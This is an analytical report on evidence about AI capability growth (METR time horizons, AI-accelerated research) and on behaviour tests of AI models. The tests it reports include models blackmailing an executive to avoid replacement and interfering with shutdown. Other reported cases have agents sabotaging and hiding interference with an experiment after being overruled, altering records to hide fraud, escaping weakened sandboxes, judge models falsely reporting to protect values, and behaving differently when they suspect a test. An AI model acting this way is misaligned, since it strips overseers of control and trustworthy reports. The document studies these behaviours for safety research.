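A person's present probability for A is the average of her probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is. So if there are two possible results and one would raise her confidence in A, the other must lower it. In the invented example, the undecided reader gives the event a 37.5% chance. Her probability for A would rise to 0.80 if the event happened and fall to 0.32 if it didn't, and 0.375 × 0.80 + 0.625 × 0.32 = 0.50, her starting probability.

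Good behaviour in a test may only slightly lower the probability that a model is dangerous. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of misbehaving in the test and a safe one has a 1% chance. If someone initially thinks the model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, misbehaviour raises the probability that it is dangerous to 91%, but good behaviour lowers it only to 48%. A pessimist can therefore take a bad result very seriously and find a good one barely reassuring. But if she treats a bad result as proof of dangerous goals, she can't also treat a good result as proof that the model is hiding them.

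An optimist breaks the same rule if he says that every repaired failure shows how well people cope and every quiet month shows there was nothing to fear. He could avoid this by naming a number of failures, or a repair time, that would worry him. A pragmatist breaks the rule by praising the safeguards both when a company delays a model and when it releases the model on schedule. She would do better to say beforehand which test results should cause a delay, then see whether they do. A doubter who takes each failure of a language model as proof that the method is hopeless can't dismiss each success as a trick. He has to name a task he thinks the method will never manage, and stand by that test if a model succeeds.

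## Evidence on how capable AI is and how fast it is changing

The doubters' case depends most on how capable AI is. Pragmatists who expect slow effects can accept that technical progress is rapid, but their view requires it to reach the rest of society gradually. Researchers can measure both the progress and its spread, and by late 2026 they had results from timed tasks, puzzles, unsolved mathematical problems, AI companies' internal records and surveys of employers.

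### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of AI capability is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) at the evaluator METR proposed it because ordinary benchmark scores are hard to relate to the real world. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the measurement procedure.

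1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity whose results a computer can mark.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt most of the tasks against the clock. METR averages the times of those who succeed.
3. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people needed, then finds the task length at which that chance is 50%.

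The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. It is often misread as the time an agent can work alone, but agents usually finish several times faster than people. The people METR times are also more like new hires than employees who know the project. Success varies even between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

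In May 2026, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about 16 hours. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that 50% success is a low bar and that reliability is the main weakness of these systems. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reported that the same model's horizon at 80% success was only about 4 hours. Those two horizons imply that β is about 1. If the curve held at higher success rates, the model would reach 99% success only on tasks of about ten minutes or less, by this report's extrapolation. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one.

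### From one hour to 27 hours

The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached as much as 27 hours by November 2026, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold each year. The horizon kept rising for the six months after Marcus said, in May 2026, that nobody knew whether it would.

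However, the two horizons come from different tests. METR's earlier tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours, so its researchers added longer, harder tasks. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months is a doubling every 4.2 months, a little slower than the fitted trend. The difference shows how much the estimated doubling time depends on which models and tasks one compares.

Individual horizons are also imprecise. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the plausible range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The growth rate is more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for errors in the human completion times. A systematic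 error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which has not been checked.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks we can learn almost nothing of substance from METR's time-horizon measure. He points out that the tasks rarely punish mistakes, seldom limit resources and never involve dealing with other agents. These serious differences from ordinary work make it risky to infer from a 27-hour horizon that AI can do most jobs that take a person three days. Whether they also make the trend meaningless depends on whether AI is improving at ordinary work.

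### Work without an answer key

METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the normal-technology essay, said the weakness on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him. The research group Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that lead its index of general capability, on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

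The most detailed figures on real work come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often agents completed the company's researchers' tasks on their own.

| Human time the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. This shows that progress extends beyond benchmarks. But that length is far shorter than METR's horizons would suggest, and it varies with the work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

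Naam finds that, at 80% success, AI handles tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after an adjustment in AI's favour) and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. He also finds that the OpenAI figure has grown much more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts predicted. Growth may look somewhat slower than it is, because researchers who trust their agents more will probably give them harder tasks, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

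### Puzzles and proofs

Some doubters expect AI to fail on any task unlike its training material. ARC-AGI-3 tests this directly by putting an AI system into small game-like worlds without instructions, where it has to work out the rules and the aim by acting. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve all of its worlds, while leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's figures in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

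The difference between 70% and 100% came from the software around the model. Marcus similarly attributes recent progress in general largely to tools such as code interpreters and checkers rather than to bigger language models. He may well be right about the cause, but anyone who has to control the system still has to deal with the combined capabilities of the model and its tools.

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that AI can make new discoveries. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* mentions that the proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* notes that Fable 5.2 has also solved two open problems in theoretical physics, one of them largely without help.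 METR observed that improvement in AI's scores on mathematics tests had not sped up much during the period when AI began solving these famous problems, so benchmarks can understate progress as well as overstate it.

Proving a theorem suits AI unusually well because the problem is stated exactly, a computer can check the answer, and repeated failures do no harm. Few tasks in a hospital or a ministry have these features.

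### AI that speeds up AI research

Safeguards will have less time to keep up if AI helps to build its successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at whether this has begun. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's test scores, training data and staff. As mentioned earlier, they estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The baseline was March 2024 to October 2025, and the plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times.

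The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considers this number very uncertain. People still directed the research and used AI mainly as an assistant.

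Staff who used the best internal model reckoned that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these quick polls as very weak evidence, but even if they were accurate, they would be compatible with a company that moved only twice as fast. Morris mentions the relevant rule, Amdahl's law, which comes from computing:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Here f is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. If AI speeds up 55% of the work twelvefold and the rest is unchanged, the work as a whole goes about twice as fast. Making AI infinitely fast at that 55% would make the whole only 2.2 times as fast. Further acceleration depends on AI taking over the other 45%. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the work and it has little confidence in that conclusion.

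Outsiders can't check most of this. METR says that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers speed up. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but found it hard to say exactly how much AI was contributing. A sceptic complained that the report "is missing too much". Anthropic's reason is plausible, but the removal leaves the public relying on the judgement of an evaluator that needs the company's permission to see the evidence.

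The published part can be read in other ways. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a single jump in ability. Without that jump, the scores show progress speeding up by a factor of only 1.4. Anthropic's gain also looks smaller when compared with rivals' models than with its own earlier ones, so some of it may have been catching up. Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the scores were not METR's main evidence, only the part Anthropic had left visible. Ord's reading is a good reason to doubt the figure of two, but it still implies an acceleration.

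Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two years of progress in one year. In August the company reported a speed-up of "less than a factor of 2", and METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private scores. In November Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market flotation that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace and what it expected from future models.

In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly gave participants one of two Claude models and asked them to make a training program run faster. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours. Random assignment makes it likely that the model caused the difference, but the study was a pilot with a single task.

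The other study supports doubters more. Volunteers had spent two years refining a method of training a small language model, and METR asked six AI models to improve it further. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reported in July that the best two achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, in runs that could spend up to $10,000 each. People had spent very roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain. The models tested, which newer ones have since replaced, were therefore still poor substitutes for experts on an open-ended problem.

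### Why businesses are slower

Most American organisations still used AI lightly or not at all in late 2026. US Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* show that a quarter of businesses used it, although the share was above 60% in computing and publishing. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, 16% of employees said they used AI at work every day in the third quarter, and 53% said they used it at least a few times a year. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies saw any effect from AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown.

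Adoption also comes in bursts. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows daily use at work rising from 15% to 23% between April and November 2025, with almost all of the increase before the end of August. (NORC and Gallup asked different questions, so Gallup's lower figure for 2026 is no sign of a decline.)

Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, says that people who think AI is a normal technology, as he does, prefer market indicators to capability charts. Revenue growth is one market indicator that doesn't support their view. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 at the time of writing.

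AI revenue can grow rapidly even when only a quarter of businesses use AI, because some customers use so much of it. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 a day. Adoption takes longer elsewhere because employers have to trust the system, reorganize work around it and answer for its mistakes. Models' time horizons can double twice before a company such as a bank decides whether to use them for a task such as answering letters. Morris gives the example of self-driving cars, which have a better safety record than human drivers but have spread slowly because of regulation, infrastructure and public suspicion.

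Although AI capabilities are advancing fast, slow adoption limits the power that people hand over to AI. This makes passive loss of control less likely for now and gives legislators time to act. But it offers little protection inside AI companies, where adoption is fastest.

### Which abilities matter for loss of control

An AI system that worked against its developers would need to carry out long plans without help and, in most scenarios, break into computers. If it could also do AI research, it might make itself or its successors more capable. METR's time horizons give some evidence about whether AI can carry out long plans, but in METR's tests the agent can recover from mistakes and nobody is trying to stop it.

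The evidence on computer security is stronger. OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 Astra to have met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which ranks above "High". Rodriguez reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser. The July 2026 breach of the model-sharing site Hugging Face is a reason to take such results seriously outside the laboratory. On AI research, Astra is the first model OpenAI has released after rating it "High" for self-improvement.

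ARC-AGI-3 and the mathematical proofs provide little direct evidence about whether AI can be controlled. They count against the view that AI can't handle anything new. General problem-solving ability would help a system that was trying to escape, but a system that can prove theorems may still be unable to hide a copy of itself. Business adoption is an equally poor guide to what a system could do if it tried.

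Marcus's point about reliability also has less force here than it does in an office. An employer wants nearly every attempt to succeed, whereas a system trying to break out may need to succeed only once. If each attempt had a 1% chance and the attempts were independent, 300 attempts would give

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

This assumes that nobody notices the failures and steps in. Unreliable AI is therefore reassuring mainly if the monitoring is good, so the argument shifts from how capable AI is to how well monitoring detects its failures.

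### How the doubters' and pragmatists' claims have fared

Named skeptics of AI's capabilities have made few predictions precise enough to check, and the results are mixed. Bender and Koller's 2020 octopus argument was wrong as a forecast of what chatbots would be unable to do, although it was about systems trained only on text, and today's models also learn from images and human feedback.

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis did better in May 2025, when they ridiculed a forecast in Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph*. The forecast was that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most messy intellectual tasks that take people over an hour. Two months before that deadline, OpenAI's agents were completing 23% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks. If those tasks are a fair sample, Marcus and Davis were right to reject the forecast.

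In early 2026, internetofbugs saw no evidence that AI could improve itself without human direction. In the strict sense there is still none, but the share of Anthropic's research work that Claude leads under supervision rose from almost none early in the year to about a quarter by August, which weakens his position.

People who worry about AI have also misjudged its pace. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI takeover, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The scenario *AI 2027* greatly overestimated the pace and depicted agents handling months-long software tasks by now.

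Two of the doubters' broader claims have turned out to be wrong. Language models and the systems built around them can produce new knowledge, and progress did not stall when the returns from larger training runs shrank in 2024. The doubters' claim that these systems lack the reliability and judgement for most unsupervised professional work still holds. So does the pragmatists' claim that organisations adopt AI much more slowly than its abilities grow, though no one has yet observed this over the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

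The claims that matter most for control are still untested. Nobody knows whether present methods will level off before AI can do long, unfamiliar work reliably, and a trend that has held since 2025 isn't enough evidence to tell. No one has shown that slow adoption will keep AI from gaining power once employers find the systems reliable. The evidence on AI research is relevant to a narrower version of the pragmatists' case, in which slow change gives safeguards time to mature. At the company METR examined, that time is probably getting shorter.

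## Evidence from tests of how AI systems behave

An AI system able to escape human control might never try, and people might catch it if it did. Capability scores can't show whether a system pursues goals that nobody intended or whether people would detect it. Researchers study both questions by putting models in invented situations and counting how often they take particular actions.

### How a behaviour test works

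Researchers write a scenario that gives a model a job, some tools and some information. They add a conflict, such as a manager who plans to replace the model, or a temptation, such as a task it can finish only by breaking a rule. They then run the scenario many times, because a model can respond differently to the same input. A second AI model, the judge, usually reads the record of each run and decides whether the behaviour being tested for occurred. The rate is the share of runs in which that behaviour occurred.

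A careful study also has a control condition, which is the same scenario without the conflict or temptation. If the model misbehaves just as often in the control condition, the conflict or temptation was not the cause.

A rate of zero can mean little if there were few runs. When a behaviour never occurs in n runs, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true rate (the Wilson interval) runs from zero up to

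3.84 / (n + 3.84)

This is about 16% for 20 runs and 4% for 100. Neither test is likely to reveal a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs, but a model that did a million such jobs a day would do it about a thousand times.

High rates are also easy to misread. If a model blackmails somebody in 96% of runs, that is its rate in a situation the researchers designed, and it is very weak evidence of how often such situations arise.

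### The blackmail and shutdown tests of 2025

That 96% comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study of 16 models from several developers. Each model played an assistant that could read and send a fictional company's emails without human approval. In the main scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In another, somebody claiming to represent a rival company asked for confidential blueprints. The researchers varied whether the model faced replacement, and whether its instructions gave it a goal, such as serving American interests, that the company was now abandoning. They ran each version 100 times per model.

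| What the model faced | Behaviour counted | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement and a conflict over goals | Blackmail | 96% | 95% | 80% | 65% |
| Replacement only | Blackmail | 86% | 78% | about 0% | 1% |
| A conflict over goals only | Leaking documents | 57% | 100% | 99% | 4% |
| Neither | Either | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row is good evidence that the threats and conflicts caused the misbehaviour. The middle rows suggest that the models misbehaved for different reasons. GPT-4.1 did not blackmail anyone just to avoid replacement, but it nearly always leaked documents in pursuit of the goal in its instructions, which looks more like stubborn obedience than a drive to survive. Opus 4 usually resorted to blackmail even when its replacement had the same goals. Anthropic's researchers suspected several causes, including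 a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests, and suspicion of the set-up. Instrumental convergence fits Opus 4's results much better than GPT-4.1's.

Instructions did not reliably prevent the behaviour. When the researchers told Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37% and its rate of leaking documents from 96% to 75%.

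Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested resistance to shutdown more directly in the same year. It gave models a series of simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut the computer down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers also told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100.

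### Were the scenarios contrived?

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought ambiguous instructions explained Palisade's results. The models had been told to finish the problems, which a shutdown would prevent. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda told the models explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models stopped interfering. They concluded that the models had been trying to complete the task, not to preserve themselves.

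Palisade's researchers replied in September 2025 with a much larger set of experiments. They agreed that wording mattered a great deal, but found that some models still interfered with shutdown after explicit instructions not to, at rates of up to 97% under some conditions. Ambiguity alone would not explain why models were also less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers normally put their standing rules.

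Rajamanoharan and Nanda make a strong case about motive, which matters for claims that AI "wants" to live. Motive matters less for control. A system that keeps running because it gives too much weight to its first instruction has still escaped correction, though a developer may be able to fix that by wording the instructions more clearly.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), criticised the whole field of research on AI "scheming". They compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, in which enthusiastic researchers read too much into striking anecdotes, used weak controls and never settled what would count as language. Summerfield and colleagues saw the same faults in research on scheming, as well as a habit of describing models in terms of human motives.

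The blackmail study can't be accused of relying on anecdotes, because it had a control condition and 100 runs per model. But its scenarios were contrived, as critics charge and Anthropic admits. Its researchers kept rewriting the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They implied that honest persuasion had already failed and that nobody could reach the board, so blackmail seemed to be the only option. They also placed the affair and the model's replacement close together in a short set of emails, which may have hinted that the model should use the affair to prevent its replacement.

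The researchers closed off the alternatives because giving every model the same single way to misbehave made the models easier to compare. They also wanted to know whether the models had any limits they would not cross. An improbable scenario is acceptable for that purpose, much as a crash test is useful even though few drivers hit a concrete wall head-on. The study shows that safety training in 2025 did not reliably prevent serious misconduct under pressure, but an employer can't use it to estimate how likely an AI assistant is to blackmail the staff.

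### Sabotage, fraud and dishonest judges

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new failures in models from six developers. They explored many simulated workplaces, selected the worst behaviour and measured how often it recurred, with 20 runs per model. They warn against using the rates to rank developers, because they developed each scenario against particular models.

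In one scenario, an agent at a fictional AI laboratory had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds and its manager had overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, hid its interference once, and the other ten models never hid any interference in 200 runs. Several of those ten openly blocked or changed the experiment, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 runs and GPT-5.5 in 7. A manager can reverse an open intervention, but these agents still overrode a decision they had no authority to make.

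Another scenario tested the opposite failure, in which an agent does harm by obeying its user. The founder of a failing company asked an agent to tidy up records in a way that would hide a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered the records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. In other runs, GPT-5.5 recognised the fraud and warned the investors, against the founder's orders. OpenAI's published rules for its models prohibit both responses and require the model to refuse.

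The experiment with the clearest design concerns detection. AI companies increasingly use one model to judge another's conduct, so Lynch and colleagues tested whether a judge model would report honestly when the consequences conflicted with its preferences. The judges were given records of a Claude model refusing, for ethical reasons, to help with political surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems. They had to report whether the Claude model had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no.

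The researchers then changed one sentence, which described how the developer would use the answer. When a truthful "no" would help to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview falsely answered "yes" in 85.6% of cases and Opus 4.8 did so in 74.4%. When a false "yes" would help to train them out instead, the rates fell to 16.7% and 3.3%. The records were identical, so the change in consequences must have caused the change in answers.

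A stricter definition of following instructions cut Mythos Preview's rate to 6.7%, mainly because it began refusing to answer, which Anthropic's rules permit. When the researchers instead added an official option to decline, most Claude judges usually took it, but Sonnet 4.6 still gave the false answer in 26.7% of cases. Other developers' models gave far fewer false answers in the original experiment. However, the records concerned values that Claude models in particular tend to defend, and records on other subjects might have led other models to give false answers.

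Pessimists can point out that instrumental convergence predicts that systems will resist changes to their own values or their successors' values. Optimists can reply that the judges were defending decent values that their developer had taught them. Both are right, because a system can be aligned without being controllable. A judge that lies to protect a good value still gives its developer false information, and the developer would have no way to correct the judge if the value turned out to be bad.

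Monitoring AI agents is getting harder in other ways too. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) drew on AISI's pre-release tests of models. They found that many properties that help a monitor catch a misbehaving agent were weakening, some faster than expected. Pachocki expects current methods of checking alignment to weaken too.

### Wrong goals or a "hot mess"?

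The runs in which GPT-5.5 first covered up a fraud and then exposed it raise a doubt about whether such behaviour reflects any stable goal. Researchers at Anthropic examined this in a paper presented at a leading machine-learning conference in April 2026. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, describes their method, which separates two sources of error. If a model answers the same question many times, then

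average squared error = (average answer − correct answer)² + variance of the answers

Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 is consistently wrong, and its average squared error of 16 comes entirely from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 half the time has the same average squared error, but its answers are scattered around the correct one, so the error comes entirely from variance.

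The Anthropic researchers found that errors became more scattered as tasks got harder. They predicted that future AI would sometimes cause accidents through unpredictable behaviour (a "hot mess") but would be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The finding is evidence for Belrose and Pope, who doubt that models have "true goals", and against MIRI's expectation that more capable systems will be more coherent.

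Kinne objects that the method needs questions with known answers and so can't assess open-ended work, where the failures that matter most would occur. Inconsistent answers to hard questions may also reflect limited ability rather than the lack of a goal, just as a beginner at chess plays erratically in a hard position while still trying to win. If so, the answers would become more consistent as ability improved.

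### Escapes from a weakened sandbox

The most encouraging recent figures come from Anthropic's tests of whether a model will leave its sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox, so the tests mainly measured what models would do given the chance. Most of the tasks could not be completed inside the sandbox, so a well-behaved model had to accept failing them.

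| Model | Share of scenarios in which it used credentials or files from outside |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The rate for Mythos models fell by more than 90% while the models became more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect fixes to stop working when systems gain new abilities, and that did not happen here. But 3.1% is still more than 50 scenarios, and these models run continually in real workplaces.

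Anthropic's other evidence suggests that its models break rules mostly to get a job done. In a September 2026 document on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described lapses in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored and judged that they served the user's task, not a separate aim. In this monitoring, Anthropic found no sustained strategic deception and no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). During outside testing, however, a partner saw the model read files beyond its permitted environment. Cutting corners is less sinister than plotting, but a more capable agent could still do a lot of damage that way.

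### Which training carries over to new situations?

Several later Claude models never blackmailed anyone in the original 2025 test, according to the Brazilian report *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (Exame, 2026). Anthropic cautioned that the models might have learned about the test, and that a good score did not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere.

Anthropic says models learned the original behaviour from stories in which an AI rebels when somebody tries to switch it off. The Jerusalem Post reports that the company responded with new training data, including material that explains the principles behind good conduct. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training on cases that resembled the test improved the test score but not behaviour in separate audits. Training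 a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas brought its own misconduct in the test close to zero, even though giving advice is very different from being an agent under threat. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about well-behaved AI also helped.

This matters to the dispute over whether developers get what they train for. If training a model on how to advise people changes how it acts when its own position is at stake, then training can affect behavior in situations it did not cover. The comparison also shows that training on near-copies of a test improves the score and little else, so a developer could mistake a better score for a broader change in behavior.

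In December 2026, however, Jack Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over, while Lindsey was describing what usually happens. Together they count against both the optimists' hope that good behaviour spreads easily from one situation to another and the claim that it never does.

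### When a model suspects a test

All these results depend on models behaving in tests as they would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines that assumption. In one version of the 2025 study, Anthropic's researchers told Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs it had called real and 6.5% of those it had called a test.

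The gap doesn't prove that suspecting a test restrained the model. Nobody assigned its beliefs at random, and the reasoning that led it towards blackmail might also have led it to say that the situation was real. A later experiment gives better evidence because the researchers changed the suspicion directly. Lynch and colleagues report that when the researchers suppressed the activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represented being in a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. So part of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test. But 7% is far below Opus 4's 96%, which suggests that most of the improvement was real, provided that the suppression was thorough.

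A little arithmetic shows how suspicion can distort a trend:

observed rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Here s is the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, a is its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and b is its rate in the others. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and 40% when it does not. If it suspects a test half the time, the observed rate is 20.5%. If its successor has the same two rates but suspects a test 95% of the time, the observed rate is about 3%. This would look like a large improvement to the developer, but the two models would be equally dangerous outside the laboratory.

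No published result shows that this explains the fall in the sandbox figures, but the possibility is hard to dismiss. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion of being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that one model considered 96% of the time that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such figures also exclude any model that recognises a test without mentioning it.

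Models that suspect they are being tested don't always behave better. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro said in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It secretly interfered in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. These numbers are too small to show an effect, but a model could conceivably misbehave because it takes the scenario for a game. Critics who think contrived tests exaggerate the danger can therefore cite evaluation awareness too.

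### What METR made of Anthropic's risk report

Developers have to judge from all this evidence whether a model is safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out its reasoning as a chain of claims. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and it expects the misalignment it knows about to do little harm. It considers it very unlikely that a model has severe, undetected misalignment that would affect its behaviour everywhere. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

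Anthropic supports its judgement of "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence, including its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones. Each line alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is reasonable if they would fail for different reasons. However, a model that could tell when it was being tested could undermine more than one of them at once. Anthropic says in the report's limitations that this evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

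In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment had indeed been low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

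The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, though Jurkovic and colleagues say the company removed nothing and none of their conclusions changed. A company is unlikely to welcome such criticism, which makes it more believable that the reviewers wrote what they thought.

Their reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement, because safety that depends on limited ability lasts only as long as the limits do, and METR's own measurements show abilities growing quickly. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes how Anthropic updated its argument in November. The company accepted that Mythos 5.2 was better at acting covertly and that this weakened some of its claims, but thought its conclusion still had more than enough support. Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that the risk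 was still low, but worried that a company which assesses only what has changed since the last model could excuse a series of small changes until the original argument no longer held.

### Reading a low rate and a high one

An optimist may fairly conclude from a low rate of misbehavior that training has changed how a model behaves in situations like the test. The conclusion is stronger if the scenarios were new to the model and the rate stays low when researchers suppress the model's suspicion that it is being tested. A low rate on a famous test, such as the blackmail scenario, is very weak evidence about behavior in other scenarios. A pessimist may give the result less weight if the model suspected a test but, as explained earlier, should still become slightly less worried.

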